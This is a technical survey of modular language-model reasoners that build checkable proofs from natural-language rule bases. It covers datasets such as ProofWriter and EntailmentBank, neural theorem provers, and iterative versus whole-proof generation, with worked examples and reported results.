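# Modular language-model reasoners that build checkable proofs from stated premises

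## Rule bases, proof trees and the tasks these systems solve

A modular language-model reasoner answers a logic question by building a proof in small steps, with a separate component for each part of a step. The question comes with a list of facts and if-then rules in ordinary English. A selection component picks a few sentences from the list, and an inference component derives a conclusion from them. The system adds that conclusion to the list and repeats the cycle until it reaches the statement in question or runs out of options. It produces an answer and a proof that a person or a program can check line by line. The common alternative is chain of thought, in which a single language model receives the whole problem at once and writes out reasoning text before its answer.

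Most of the vocabulary comes from logic. The rule base is the full list of facts and rules, and each sentence in it is a premise, which a proof may use without justification. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an inference as a single step from some premises to one conclusion. A deductive conclusion is valid if it cannot be false when the premises are true. The premises need not be true of the real world, so a rule base can include "Cold people are quiet."

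### A small rule base with two proofs

Take three facts and five rules:

- F1: Anne is cold.
- F2: Anne is rough.
- F3: Bob is quiet.
- R1: Cold people are quiet.
- R2: Quiet, rough people are kind.
- R3: Kind people are young.
- R4: Rough people are kind.
- R5: Quiet people are tall.

The goal, meaning the statement to prove, is "Anne is young". Two different proofs reach it.

```
Proof A (three steps)

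Anne is young
├─ R3: Kind people are young
└─ Anne is kind
   ├─ R2: Quiet, rough people are kind
   ├─ F2: Anne is rough
   └─ Anne is quiet
      ├─ R1: Cold people are quiet
      └─ F1: Anne is cold

Proof B (two steps)

Anne is young
├─ R3: Kind people are young
└─ Anne is kind
   ├─ R4: Rough people are kind
   └─ F2: Anne is rough
```

These are proof trees as defined in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022). The root is the goal, the leaves are sentences from the rule base, and the nodes in between are intermediate conclusions that the system must generate. Each non-leaf node represents one inference, whose premises are the nodes directly beneath it.

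The depth of a proof is the number of inference steps on its longest path, so A has depth 3 and B has depth 2. Depth equals the number of steps here because neither tree branches into two derivations. If "Anne is rough" had needed a one-step derivation, proof A would have four steps but still have depth 3. When a statement has proofs of different depths, dataset builders have to choose which depth to assign it. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) uses the depth of the shallowest proof, so "Anne is young" would be a depth-2 question even for a system that answers it with proof A.

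A distractor is a sentence in the rule base that the proof does not need. F3 and R5 are distractors for both proofs, while R4 is a distractor for A and a premise of B. Clark and colleagues also identify critical sentences, which appear in every proof of a statement. For "Anne is young" these are F2 and R3. The statement can still be proved without R4, by proof A, but not without R3.

### Two directions of search and three possible verdicts

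*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes, for language models, the two classical ways to search for such a proof. Forward chaining starts from the facts, applies the rules that match, and adds each conclusion to the rule base until it derives the goal. If it continues until no rule adds anything new, the example yields five new facts: Anne is quiet, kind, young and tall, and Bob is tall. Backward chaining starts from the goal. Only R3 has "young" as its conclusion, so the goal reduces to the sub-goal "Anne is kind". R2 and R4 both have "kind" as their conclusion. Using R4 leaves the sub-goal "Anne is rough", which is F2, so the search ends without considering R5.

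Kazemi and colleagues give each goal one of three labels. "Anne is young" is proved. "Anne is not young" is disproved, because the rule base proves its opposite. "Bob is young" is unknown, because the rule base proves neither it nor its opposite. R3 requires Bob to be kind. R2 and R4 could each prove that he is kind, but both require him to be rough, and no fact states that he is rough and no rule concludes that anyone is. The rule base also cannot prove that Bob is not young, since none of its rules has a negative conclusion.

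Under the open-world assumption, the rule base is a partial description of its world, so a statement it neither proves nor refutes is unknown. The closed-world assumption treats the rule base as complete, so any statement it fails to prove, such as "Bob is young", is false.

When a system answers "unknown", or "false" under the closed-world assumption, only because its search found no proof, there is no proof tree to check. Such cases are common, making up about 8,000 of some 20,000 questions in the deepest test set of the ProofWriter dataset, described below. Kazemi and colleagues found that chain of thought did poorly on questions labelled "unknown", and they point out that no natural chain of thought exists for them.

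### Five recurring test sets

Later datasets followed the design of RuleTaker, which Clark and colleagues released in 2020. A program randomly generates a small set of facts and rules in a formal language, derives everything that follows from them, and picks questions from both the statements it derived and those it could not. It then uses templates to turn the facts, rules and questions into English. Some rule bases describe people and their attributes, as in the Anne example, and others describe animals that chase, like or eat one another. True and false answers are equally common, so random guessing scores 50%.

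The same group soon revised it. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presents both a proof-writing model and a dataset, and later systems have repeatedly used the dataset. The group regenerated rule bases to remove some errors in the treatment of negation, added an open-world version with the label "unknown", and supplied all possible proofs with each provable question. Although the puzzles are small, some of the deepest questions have more than 3,000 proofs.

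Template English is so monotonous that a system might succeed on it by learning the templates. To test for that, Clark and colleagues built ParaRules by having crowdworkers rewrite each rule, and the facts about each person, in their own words. A statement that Alan is blue can become "He often feels rather blue," but the logic stays the same. The best model trained only on template English scored 66.6% on ParaRules, while a model also trained on paraphrases scored 98.8%. The rewriting also introduced some noise, and Kazemi and colleagues manually checked and repaired the 500 test questions they used.

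*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA to test models on questions they could not answer from memory. A program invents a hierarchy of fictional concepts ("wumpus" in place of "cat") and asks whether some individual has a certain property. Every proof repeats one form of inference: all cats are carnivores, Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore. The logic is simpler than ProofWriter's, with no rules like R2 that have two conditions. But each question has exactly one proof, distractors block obvious shortcuts, and the sentences are regular enough for a program to translate a model's chain of thought back into logic and grade every step.

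People wrote the proofs in EntailmentBank. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) trained three student annotators to explain the answers to grade-school science questions as trees of simple facts, which took about 20 minutes per question. The system receives the question and its correct answer, so it only has to produce the tree. In the easiest version, it gets exactly the sentences it needs. A harder version adds 15 to 20 distractors, and in the hardest the system must find its premises in a corpus of science facts.

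EntailmentBank also has a looser standard for a step than the generated sets, since a conclusion counts if a person would typically infer it. One annotated step combines the fact that animals need warmth to survive as winter comes with the fact that thick fur can keep an animal warm, and concludes that thick fur can be used for keeping warm as winter comes. The conclusion is sensible, but no rule in the input licenses it the way R3 licenses "Anne is young". Results on EntailmentBank and ProofWriter therefore measure rather different things.

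| Test set | Size | Depth or length | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker (Clark and colleagues) | Five sets of 100,000 questions; 1–16 facts and 1–9 rules per rule base | Depth 0–5 | True or false, closed world |
| ProofWriter dataset (Tafjord and colleagues) | Five sets of about 100,000 questions, in a closed-world and an open-world version | Depth 0–5 | True or false, or true, false or unknown; proofs supplied |
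| ParaRules (Clark and colleagues) | About 40,000 questions on some 2,400 rule bases | Depth 0–4 in the reported test results | True or false, closed world |
| PrOntoQA (Saparov and He) | A program generates questions on demand; 400 per setting in the original experiments | 1, 3 or 5 steps | True or false, with a chain of thought that a program can grade |
| EntailmentBank (Dalvi and colleagues) | 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps in all | 1–17 steps, 3.2 on average | A proof tree |

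### Right answers with bad proofs

Suppose a model correctly concludes that Anne is young, but its proof is that Anne is cold and cold people are young. The model invented the rule about cold people, since nothing in the rule base connects being cold with being young. Its output is correct under answer accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, but not under proof accuracy, which also requires a correct proof.

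Kazemi and colleagues read the proofs for 50 depth-5 ProofWriter questions that PaLM 540B, a large Google language model, had answered correctly by chain of thought. Only 28% of the proofs were correct. In 48% of the cases, the model had hallucinated facts or rules that mostly served as shortcuts to the right label. The sample is small, and a guess is right about half the time because the only possible labels are "proved" and "disproved". Even so, a gap this large between correct answers and correct proofs is hard to attribute to luck.

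The results on PrOntoQA are less bleak. Saparov and He graded the chains of thought of InstructGPT and GPT-3, two OpenAI models, and found that answer accuracy tracked proof accuracy quite well, provided that the grading let the model skip steps or combine two rules into one. They concluded that answer accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning. The unique proofs and deliberate distractors probably help, since they leave fewer ways to reach the right answer by accident. The grading is also lenient in that it passes a proof containing invalid steps if some acceptable path leads to the goal.

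Their analysis also showed that a system can fail to select useful steps even when its inferences are sound. On the five-step fictional questions, 93.2% of InstructGPT's individual steps were strictly valid. Most failed proofs first went wrong at a step that was valid but useless, the equivalent of deriving "Anne is tall" on the way to "Anne is young". The model then often failed to return to the correct proof.

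A model may also answer correctly without relying on the premises. Clark and colleagues tested this with their model, which outputs only "true" or "false" and was 99.4% accurate on the questions they used. They took questions it had rightly called true and removed a critical sentence from each rule base, which should always have switched the answer to false. The answer switched 81% of the time. In the other cases the model still answered "true", although no proof remained.

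More recent work describes the same problem, but with weaker evidence for this kind of question. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) opens with a ProofWriter problem that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both answer correctly, although two of GPT-3.5-Turbo's steps introduce unsupported information and a third contradicts the premises. This is one example from an old model. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) reports a more systematic test on PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors in reasoning. Giving newer models the correct answer did not consistently improve their results, so having the right answer evidently does not ensure the right steps.

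An answer's trace is the recorded sequence of selections and inferences that leads to it. A trace is connected if every sentence it uses is a given premise or an earlier conclusion, so a trace that uses "cold people are young" is not connected. A connected trace is valid if each conclusion also follows from the sentences selected for it. A trace that goes straight from "Anne is quiet" and R5 to "Anne is young" is connected but invalid.

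A trace is faithful if the system computed its answer from it, so that changing the trace would change the answer. Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish because an unfaithful trace can look flawless. A model might choose "true" because of a statistical quirk of the dataset and then write out proof B without an error. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) cites recent analyses in which models reached correct answers through unfaithful intermediate steps. Checking only the finished proof can expose an invented rule or a bad inference, but it can't show whether the answer came from the proof. To ensure that it did, the system must be designed so that it can reach an answer only through the steps.

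## Neural theorem provers before large language models

Some provers built before large language models already had that property. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017) introduced the neural theorem prover in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*. It scores the proofs it can construct for a statement, and its answer is always the best of those scores. The prover works on a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules like those of a rule base, but in predicate notation. For example, rough(Anne) means "Anne is rough", and kind(X) ← rough(X) means "Rough people are kind", where X can be anyone.

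The method follows the backward chaining of Prolog, a logic programming language. Prolog compares symbols exactly, so a proof fails if a rule requires rough(Anne) but the available fact is harsh(Anne). Rocktäschel and Riedel give the example of a rule about grandfatherOf that can't be used to answer a question about grandpaOf. They wanted a prover that could use the rule anyway and learn from data which symbols mean nearly the same thing.

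### Turning a proof into a score

In Prolog, unification matches a goal with a fact or the conclusion of a rule, and fills in variables such as X. The neural theorem prover gives every predicate and name a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. It replaces Prolog's test of whether two symbols are equal with soft unification, which measures how close their vectors are. Identical symbols score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. Because the score changes smoothly with the vectors, gradient descent can improve them, which it could not do with a yes-or-no test.

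Two modules call each other to build the proofs. OR takes a goal and tries every fact and rule on it, since any one of them might prove it. AND takes the conditions of a rule and sends each one back to OR, since the rule needs all of them. Both pass along a proof state S, which contains the variable substitutions made so far and the score so far. With v for a symbol's vector and d for the remaining depth, the definitions are:

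```
Similarity   k(a, b) = exp(−‖v_a − v_b‖)

UNIFY        new score = min(old score, k(a, b) for each pair of symbols compared)

OR(G, d, S)  = every S' in AND(B, d, UNIFY(H, G, S)),
               for every rule H ← B  (a fact is a rule with no conditions)

AND(G1 and rest, d, S)
             = every S'' in AND(rest, d, S'),
               for every S' in OR(G1 with substitutions applied, d − 1, S)

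Answer(G)    = the highest score among the states in OR(G, d, start),
               where start has no substitutions and a score of 1
```

Suppose F2 in the Anne example reads "Anne is harsh" instead of "Anne is rough". Let "harsh" and "rough" have a similarity of 0.8, and let every other pair of different words score at most 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The goal is young(Anne), and proof B now runs as follows:

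1. OR matches the goal with young(X), the conclusion of R3. The predicates are identical, so the score stays at 1, and X becomes Anne.
2. AND passes R3's condition, kind(Anne), back to OR, which matches it with the conclusion of R4. The score is still 1.
3. R4's condition is rough(Anne). Compared with the fact harsh(Anne), the predicates score 0.8 and the names score 1, so the new score is min(1, 0.8, 1) = 0.8.
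4. No conditions remain, and the finished proof scores 0.8.

OR also tries the rest of the rule base. If "tall" and "young" have a similarity of 0.3, then R5, "Quiet people are tall", matches the goal at 0.3. Its condition, quiet(Anne), follows exactly from R1 and F1. This completes a proof, with a score of 0.3, that Anne is young because she is quiet. The proof doesn't affect the result, because the prover takes the maximum score and another proof scores 0.8. But "Bob is young", which the rule base does not settle, also gets 0.3 through R5, since Bob is quiet. The prover can only give such a statement a low score, because it has no label for "unknown".

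The longer proof A also scores 0.8, because it too needs rough(Anne) and its extra steps match exactly. A minimum depends only on the weakest match, however many other weak ones there are. If R3 were "Kind people are youthful", and "youthful" had a similarity of 0.9 to "young", proof B would still score 0.8. Multiplying the similarities would give 0.72.

To train the prover, Rocktäschel and Riedel hide a known fact, have the prover try to prove it from the rest, and push its score towards 1. They also swap names in known facts to make statements that are probably false, and push their scores towards 0. Because the score is calculated with a minimum and a maximum, each correction changes only the weakest match in the best proof. In the example, only the vectors for "harsh" and "rough" would change.

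The prover can learn rules in the same way. A user supplies a template such as p(X, Y) ← q(X, Z), r(Z, Y), in which p, q and r are unknown predicates, each with its own vector. After training, the user can interpret the rule by replacing each unknown predicate with the known one whose vector is nearest. On a set of geographical facts, the prover learned that if X is located in Z and Z is located in Y, then X is located in Y.

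These traces are faithful but not necessarily valid. The premises do not include the claim that harsh people are rough, and the step depends on two vectors that training placed close together because this helped to prove known facts.

### Results and a correction

Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the prover on link prediction, the task of recovering facts missing from a knowledge base, using four small knowledge bases. Countries has 1,158 facts about 244 countries and their regions, and the test covers 20 of those countries. Kinship has 10,686 facts about 104 people, and UMLS, a medical knowledge base, has 6,529 facts about 135 concepts. Nations has 2,565 facts about 14 countries, but the test used only the facts that relate two countries.

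Rocktäschel and Riedel compared the prover with ComplEx, a model that scores facts directly from vectors and builds no proofs. On the hardest Countries task, the prover scored 56.7 out of 100 (area under the precision-recall curve) and ComplEx scored 48.4, but the prover's standard deviation over ten runs was 17.6. The prover did worse than ComplEx on Kinship and UMLS. Training the two together on shared vectors worked better, and Rocktäschel and Riedel reported that this version beat ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases.

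Some of those figures were too high. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019), which both original authors co-wrote, disclosed in a footnote that the 2017 evaluation function was faulty and had inflated the results. On Kinship, the corrected mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.60 to 0.35. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank the model gives each true fact among false variants, so 1 is perfect. The corrected table has no column for ComplEx, so the original claim to have beaten it is in doubt.

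### The cost of trying everything

An exact prover abandons a branch as soon as two symbols differ. In a neural theorem prover any two symbols match to some degree, so a branch ends only when the number of arguments differs, a rule repeats, or the proof reaches the depth limit. Rocktäschel and Riedel calculate the number of proof scores for one rule with two conditions, p(X, Y) ← q(X, Z), r(Z, Y), and 1,000 facts. The prover takes a value for Z from every fact, and for each value it compares the second condition with all 1,000 facts again. This produces 1,000,000 proof scores, of which training uses one. For Kinship, Nations and UMLS they supplied 60 rules, and the prover had to try all of them on every goal. To reduce the computation, they kept only the best few matches after the first condition.

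Greedy neural theorem provers, the subject of the 2019 paper, compare a goal with only its nearest facts and rules. In principle, ignoring the other facts doesn't change the answer, because only the best match affects it, and standard nearest-neighbour search quickly finds that match, the fact with the closest vector. Ignoring the other rules can miss a better proof, because a rule with a slightly worse match might lead to one. Minervini and colleagues found that the approach worked in practice, and it let them train on WordNet, a large database of word meanings, where the original method ran out of memory.

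On FB122, a set of 91,638 facts, the greedy prover outperformed ComplEx only on test facts that follow from logical rules. On these 6,186 facts, it reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977, against 0.887 for ComplEx. On the other 5,057 test facts, ComplEx was slightly ahead, at 0.329 to 0.313. The prover had learned its rules from the data, so its advantage on the first group is a real gain.

Conditional theorem provers learn which rules to try. In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) added a selection module that takes the goal's predicate and generates a few rules for it. In the simplest version, each predicate in a generated rule is a linear function of the goal's vector, f(x) = Wx + b, and training adjusts W and b along with the model's other parameters. On Nations, the module generated two rules per goal instead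 of the original 60.

| Mean reciprocal rank | Original prover, as published | Original prover, corrected | Greedy prover (better of two versions) | Conditional prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| UMLS | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Conditional provers are about level with greedy ones here, except on Nations. The difference was larger on CLUTRR, a test of family relationships in which models must infer, for example, that the child of a child is a grandchild. Minervini and colleagues trained on chains of two to four relationships and tested on chains of up to ten. Most ordinary neural networks lost accuracy quickly as the chains grew, while the conditional provers set a new best result. The conditional provers also reached almost perfect training accuracy in under 300 iterations, which the greedy prover never did.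 But the input was a labelled graph of relationships, and Minervini and colleagues left extracting relationships from free text as an open problem.

Other researchers also worked on the choice of rule. The prover in *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) combines soft unification with a network trained on successful proofs to pick the right rule at each step. *Neural Theorem Provers Delineating Search Area Using RNN* (2022) uses a recurrent network to narrow the search.

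### NLProlog and ordinary sentences

*NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) applied soft unification to text. The system finds the names in a sentence and treats the rest as a predicate, so "Socrates was born in Athens" becomes the predicate "ENT1 was born in ENT2" applied to Socrates and Athens. A pretrained sentence encoder turns each predicate into a vector, and the match score for two predicates is the similarity of their vectors, ½(1 + cosine). A Prolog-style prover then searches for proofs and combines the match scores in each proof by taking their minimum or product.

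A proof's score cannot rise as the proof grows, whether the score is a minimum or a product. Once the system has found a proof that scores 0.7, it can therefore drop any unfinished proof scoring below 0.7 without losing the best one. It also rejects matches below a fixed threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiments. Weber and colleagues found this pruning crucial to making the search fast enough.

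The NLProlog paper compares NLProlog with BiDAF and FastQA, two neural reading models that give no proofs, on questions that often require facts from several documents. The MedHop questions are about drug interactions, and each WikiHop question is about one kind of fact, such as a game's publisher.

| Accuracy, % (number of validation questions) | Best baseline | NLProlog | NLProlog without rules | NLProlog without trained layer for names |
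|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHop | 52.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 37.1 |
| WikiHop, publisher (54) | 75.9 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| WikiHop, developer (29) | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 41.4 |
| WikiHop, country (194) | 66.5 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| WikiHop, record label (283) | 78.1 | 79.5 | 74.9 | 64.7 |

The one clear win is on country, by about 22 questions. The leads on publisher and record label are about four questions each. On MedHop's hidden test set, accuracy was only 29.3%, 18.5 points below BiDAF, and Weber and colleagues could not determine why.

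The last two columns are more worrying for anyone who wants to check the proofs. Removing the rules lowered scores by a few points at most, but removing the trained layer that adjusts the vectors for names usually lowered them far more. One proof that a concert hall is in Russia treats the hall and the city of Saint Petersburg as nearly the same thing. The answer is right, but the proof doesn't include the fact that the hall is in Saint Petersburg, which is only implicit in a similarity score. Weber and colleagues concluded that much of the reasoning happened in the vectors. They also examined 55 questions that a baseline answered correctly and NLProlog did not, and attributed 49% of the errors to matching the wrong names, often through shortcuts such as choosing a record label from the artist's country.

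### DeepProbLog and exact logic

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) leaves the logic engine, ProbLog, unchanged and uses neural networks only to supply probabilities for facts. ProbLog is a version of Prolog in which each fact can have a probability. In the paper's example, an alarm goes off if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2), and Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it (0.5). ProbLog takes both causes into account, so the alarm has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and Mary calls with a probability of 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14. Scoring each explanation by its least probable fact and taking the maximum would give 0.2, the score of the earthquake explanation alone.

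A network that reads handwritten digits can supply ten such probabilities for an image, one per digit. The programmer writes the rule for addition, and training adjusts the network through that rule. Manhaeve and colleagues trained on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum, then tested the trained system on three-digit numbers. They also wrote a sorting program in which a network decides when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of four, it sorted lists of 64 with 100% accuracy, compared with 20.65% for a rival system, differentiable Forth.

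The drawback is that a person has to write most of the program. Symbols must still match exactly, so harsh(Anne) proves rough(Anne) only if the programmer provides a way to connect them. Researchers are still working to make such inference faster, and *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) covers DeepProbLog programs.

### From vectors to language models

Two later systems drew on this work. *NELLIE* (2022) adapts NLProlog's scoring by replacing vector similarity with the confidence of a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This fixes a basic flaw in using similarity, which is the same in both directions even though "Rex is a poodle" supports "Rex is a dog" and not the reverse.

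Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Step-by-Step Reasoning through Symbolic Verification*, used a prover of Rocktäschel and Riedel's type to extract example proofs for the prompt of a language model, GPT-2. GPT-2 writes the next step as a sentence, and a second model replaces it with the most similar fact in the knowledge base, so the system cannot invent a fact, though it may pick the wrong one. On family-relationship chains longer than the training examples, Zhang and colleagues reported that accuracy, based on human judgments of the proofs, was more than 25% higher than with chain of thought in larger models.

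Other language-model provers share features with the older ones, though they may have developed them independently. They build explicit proofs, and many learn which premises to select. LAMBADA (Kazemi et al.) also chains backward from the goal, and NLProofS (Yang et al.) also scores a proof by its weakest part.

Most modular language-model reasoners dropped predicate notation and joint training by gradient descent. They work with ordinary sentences, so they don't need to translate text into triples, and a pretrained model already relates "harsh" to "rough". But without joint training, an error in the final answer can no longer be used to update every component at once, so each component needs either its own training examples or a model that can do the job from a prompt.

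## Writing a whole proof at once or one inference at a time

A pretrained language model can learn to produce proofs from a dataset of rule bases paired with their proofs. The model can write the whole proof in one pass, or write one inference at a time while an ordinary program assembles the proof. Researchers built systems of both kinds between 2020 and 2022 on RoBERTa and T5, in sizes from 355 million to 11 billion parameters, so the reported scores reflect that generation of models.

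### PRover and the proof as a graph

*PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) presented the first system to give proofs for RuleTaker questions. RoBERTa encodes the rule base and the statement together and produces a vector for each sentence. Three classifiers then use its output. One labels the statement true or false, a node classifier marks the facts and rules that belong in the proof, and an edge classifier estimates, for each ordered pair of sentences, the probability that the first feeds into the second.

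For proof B of "Anne is young", the correct nodes are F2, R4 and R3, and the correct edges are F2→R4 and R4→R3. The graph doesn't include the intermediate conclusion "Anne is kind", so a reader has to infer it. When a rule has a condition such as "not kind", the proof also needs an extra node, which stands for anything the closed-world assumption makes false.

Some edges make no sense. Nothing should lead into a fact, for example, because a fact needs no support. PRover ignores these edges during training. When it answers a question, it passes the remaining probabilities to an integer linear program, a standard optimisation method, which picks the edges that maximise this total:

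```
sum over possible edges of   p·e + (1 − p)·(1 − e)

p = the edge classifier's probability for the edge
e = 1 if the proof includes the edge, 0 if it does not
```

The chosen graph must also be connected. Suppose the node classifier has picked F2, R4 and R3, and the edge probabilities, invented for this example, are 0.9 for F2→R4, 0.4 for R4→R3, 0.2 for F2→R3 and 0.1 for R3→R4. Keeping only the edges above 0.5 would give a total of 3.2 but leave R3 unattached. Adding R4→R3 connects it with the smallest reduction in the total, to 3.0, and produces proof B.

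PRover answered 99.3% of questions correctly, and 87.1% of its outputs had both the right answer and an exactly correct proof. The share with both fell from 98.4% at depth 0 to 65.1% at depth 5, although the average depth-5 proof had six of its seven edges right. Without any of the constraints, the overall share would have been 81.9%. Most of the benefit came from ignoring impossible edges during training. The connectivity rule made little difference, since only 57 of about 20,000 proofs were disconnected without it.

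At depth 5, about a third of the questions got a correct answer with an incorrect proof. The true-or-false classifier shares RoBERTa's output with the other two classifiers but doesn't take the proof they produce as input, so the answer doesn't depend on the proof. Saha and colleagues mention predicting the answer from the proof as an alternative. A later version, *multiPRover* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021), produces several proofs per question.

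### Writing the tree as text

EntailmentWriter, the model that Dalvi and colleagues trained on EntailmentBank, writes the tree as a single string. The input sentences have labels, each new conclusion gets a label when it first appears, and "hypot" stands for the goal. In this format, proof B is:

```
R4 & F2 -> int1: Anne is kind; R3 & int1 -> hypot
```

Unlike PRover, EntailmentWriter spells out the intermediate conclusions. Science explanations need this because their rules don't fix the wording of a conclusion as R4 does. But no program enforces the structure of the tree. Dalvi and colleagues read 50 imperfect trees and found two with conclusions that no later step used. In about a fifth of the trees, the model had picked the right premises but combined them wrongly. For example, it combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and concluded that the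 person outside could see the one inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain. Other steps relied on input sentences that they did not cite. Dalvi and colleagues proposed generating one step at a time as one remedy.

EntailmentWriter's design came from ProofWriter, which has two versions. The all-at-once version is a T5 model that writes the answer and then the full proof. Tafjord and colleagues trained and tested it on the same data as PRover. It matched PRover's answer accuracy and got 96.2% of proofs right, compared with 87.1% for PRover. At depth 5, it got 86.4% of proofs right, compared with 65.1% for PRover.

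Size probably accounts for part of this lead, since the T5 model had 11 billion parameters and PRover had about 355 million. After training on proofs up to depth 3, PRover scored 79.1% on the test set with proofs up to depth 5. On a slightly corrected version of the data, the all-at-once ProofWriter scored 83.4% with a 770-million-parameter T5 and 88.9% with the 11-billion-parameter one.

### ProofWriter's iterative version

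The iterative version of ProofWriter trains T5 on a much smaller task. Given a rule base, T5 must write one new conclusion that follows from a single rule, along with the sentences that support it. A training rule base with three derivable conclusions provides four examples. In the first, T5 must derive one conclusion from the original rule base. In the second and third, the input also includes the earlier conclusions, and T5 must derive another. In the last, the input includes all three, and the correct output is "None". The order of the conclusions is random, except that each comes after any others it depends on.

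To answer a question, a program calls the model, adds the conclusion to the rule base, and repeats until the model outputs "None". The model doesn't see the question during this process. On the Anne example, a run could go like this:

| Call | New conclusion | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1: Anne is quiet | R1, F1 |
| 2 | C2: Bob is tall | R5, F3 |
| 3 | C3: Anne is kind | R2, F2, C1 |
| 4 | C4: Anne is tall | R5, C1 |
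| 5 | C5: Anne is young | R3, C3 |
| 6 | None | |

The program now looks for "Anne is young" in the list and finds it at C5, so the answer is true. To build the proof, it looks up what C5 came from, then what C3 came from, then C1, and stops when only given premises remain. The result is proof A, which doesn't use C2 or C4. If call 3 had used R4 instead of R2, the result would have been proof B, which doesn't use C1 either.

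If the list contained the opposite statement instead, the program would answer "false". If it contained neither, the program would answer "unknown", or "false" under a closed-world assumption.

### Proofs deeper than the training examples

Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on rule bases from the sets that go up to depth 3 and tested them on questions up to depth 5. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs.

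| Depth of proof | All-at-once, closed world | Iterative, closed world | All-at-once, open world | Iterative, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.7 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 93.4 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 88.9 | 71.4 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 87.8 | 35.1 | 86.4 |

The all-at-once version is better up to depth 2. At depths 4 and 5, deeper than any of its training questions, its accuracy drops sharply, while the iterative version's declines slowly. A larger model doesn't make up for this. In the closed-world test at depth 5, the iterative method with the 770-million-parameter T5 got 85.4% of proofs right, about three times the score of the all-at-once method with the 11-billion-parameter model.

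The all-at-once method can handle deep proofs if it was trained on proofs of that depth, but it is weak at extrapolating to deeper ones. When its training included depth 5, it scored 89.3% at that depth in the closed world and 91.4% in the open world, slightly above the iterative version trained on the shallower sets.

The iterative method extrapolates better because the steps of a deep proof all look alike. By call 5 in the Anne example, "Anne is kind" is just another sentence in the input, and deriving "Anne is young" from it is no harder than if it had been there from the start. The all-at-once model has to write a longer and more deeply nested string than any it trained on, and work out every intermediate conclusion along the way. But the iterative method accumulates errors. If each step were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step proof would be right 95% of the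 time. At 95% per step, it would be right only 77% of the time. Tafjord and colleagues attribute the good results to single steps being highly reliable.

The comparison may make the iterative version look slightly better than it is. No training question went beyond depth 3, but some of the closed-world rule bases in the depth-3 set support conclusions up to depth 7, and the iterative training examples continue until nothing more can be inferred. Some of them therefore probably contained longer chains than any in the all-at-once model's training data.

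The iterative approach also did better in two other tests, though. On hand-written rule bases about birds and electric circuits, which neither version had trained on, the iterative version got 97.0% of proofs right and the all-at-once version got 84.5%. Tafjord and colleagues also trained a model to list every conclusion of a rule base in one string. On the closed-world depth-5 set, it produced exactly the right list for 44.6% of rule bases, compared with 93.9% for the iterative method.

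A model that handles longer proofs can still make more errors when the names are unfamiliar. In *FaiRR*, Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022) replaced the names in test rule bases with names absent from the training data. The logic was unchanged, but the iterative ProofWriter's proof accuracy on depth-3 questions dropped from 99.1% to 67.8%.

On the human-written proofs of EntailmentBank, working step by step helped less. *METGEN* (2022) compared EntailmentWriter, which writes the whole proof at once, with a version that writes one step at a time, both using the 770-million-parameter T5. Without distractors in the input, human raters judged 46% of the whole-proof model's trees and 47% of the stepwise model's trees valid. With distractors, the figures were 26% and 35%. Yang and colleagues also found a modest gain with distractors. Their stepwise model raised the share of fully correct trees from 27.1%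 to 31.8% and took about 0.3 seconds longer per question. Both stepwise models were given the goal and did not derive every conclusion that followed from the premises.

### How far the iterative proofs are faithful

Tafjord and colleagues call the iterative proofs faithful to the model's decisions because every step is an inference the model made during the run. The answer also depends on those inferences. If the model never derives "Anne is kind", it has no valid way to add "Anne is young" to the list, and without it the answer is no longer "true".

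In the all-at-once version, the proof can't influence the answer, because T5 writes from left to right and puts the answer first. *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (2022) notes the same problem in an EntailmentWriter-style model that starts its output with T or F, and so can output T followed by a nonsensical tree. With the 770-million-parameter T5 and training up to depth 3, the all-at-once ProofWriter answered 98.9% of open-world depth-5 questions correctly but got only 24.4% of the proofs right.

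Tafjord and colleagues tried to check all-at-once proofs by asking the same model, separately for each step, whether the conclusion followed from the sentences it cited. The model confirmed almost all of its correct proofs at depths covered in training. The largest T5, trained up to depth 3, got 35.1% of open-world depth-5 proofs correct but confirmed every step in fewer than half of those. The scoring ignored intermediate conclusions, so a proof that connected the right premises in the right order could still be scored correct if it misstated what followed from them.

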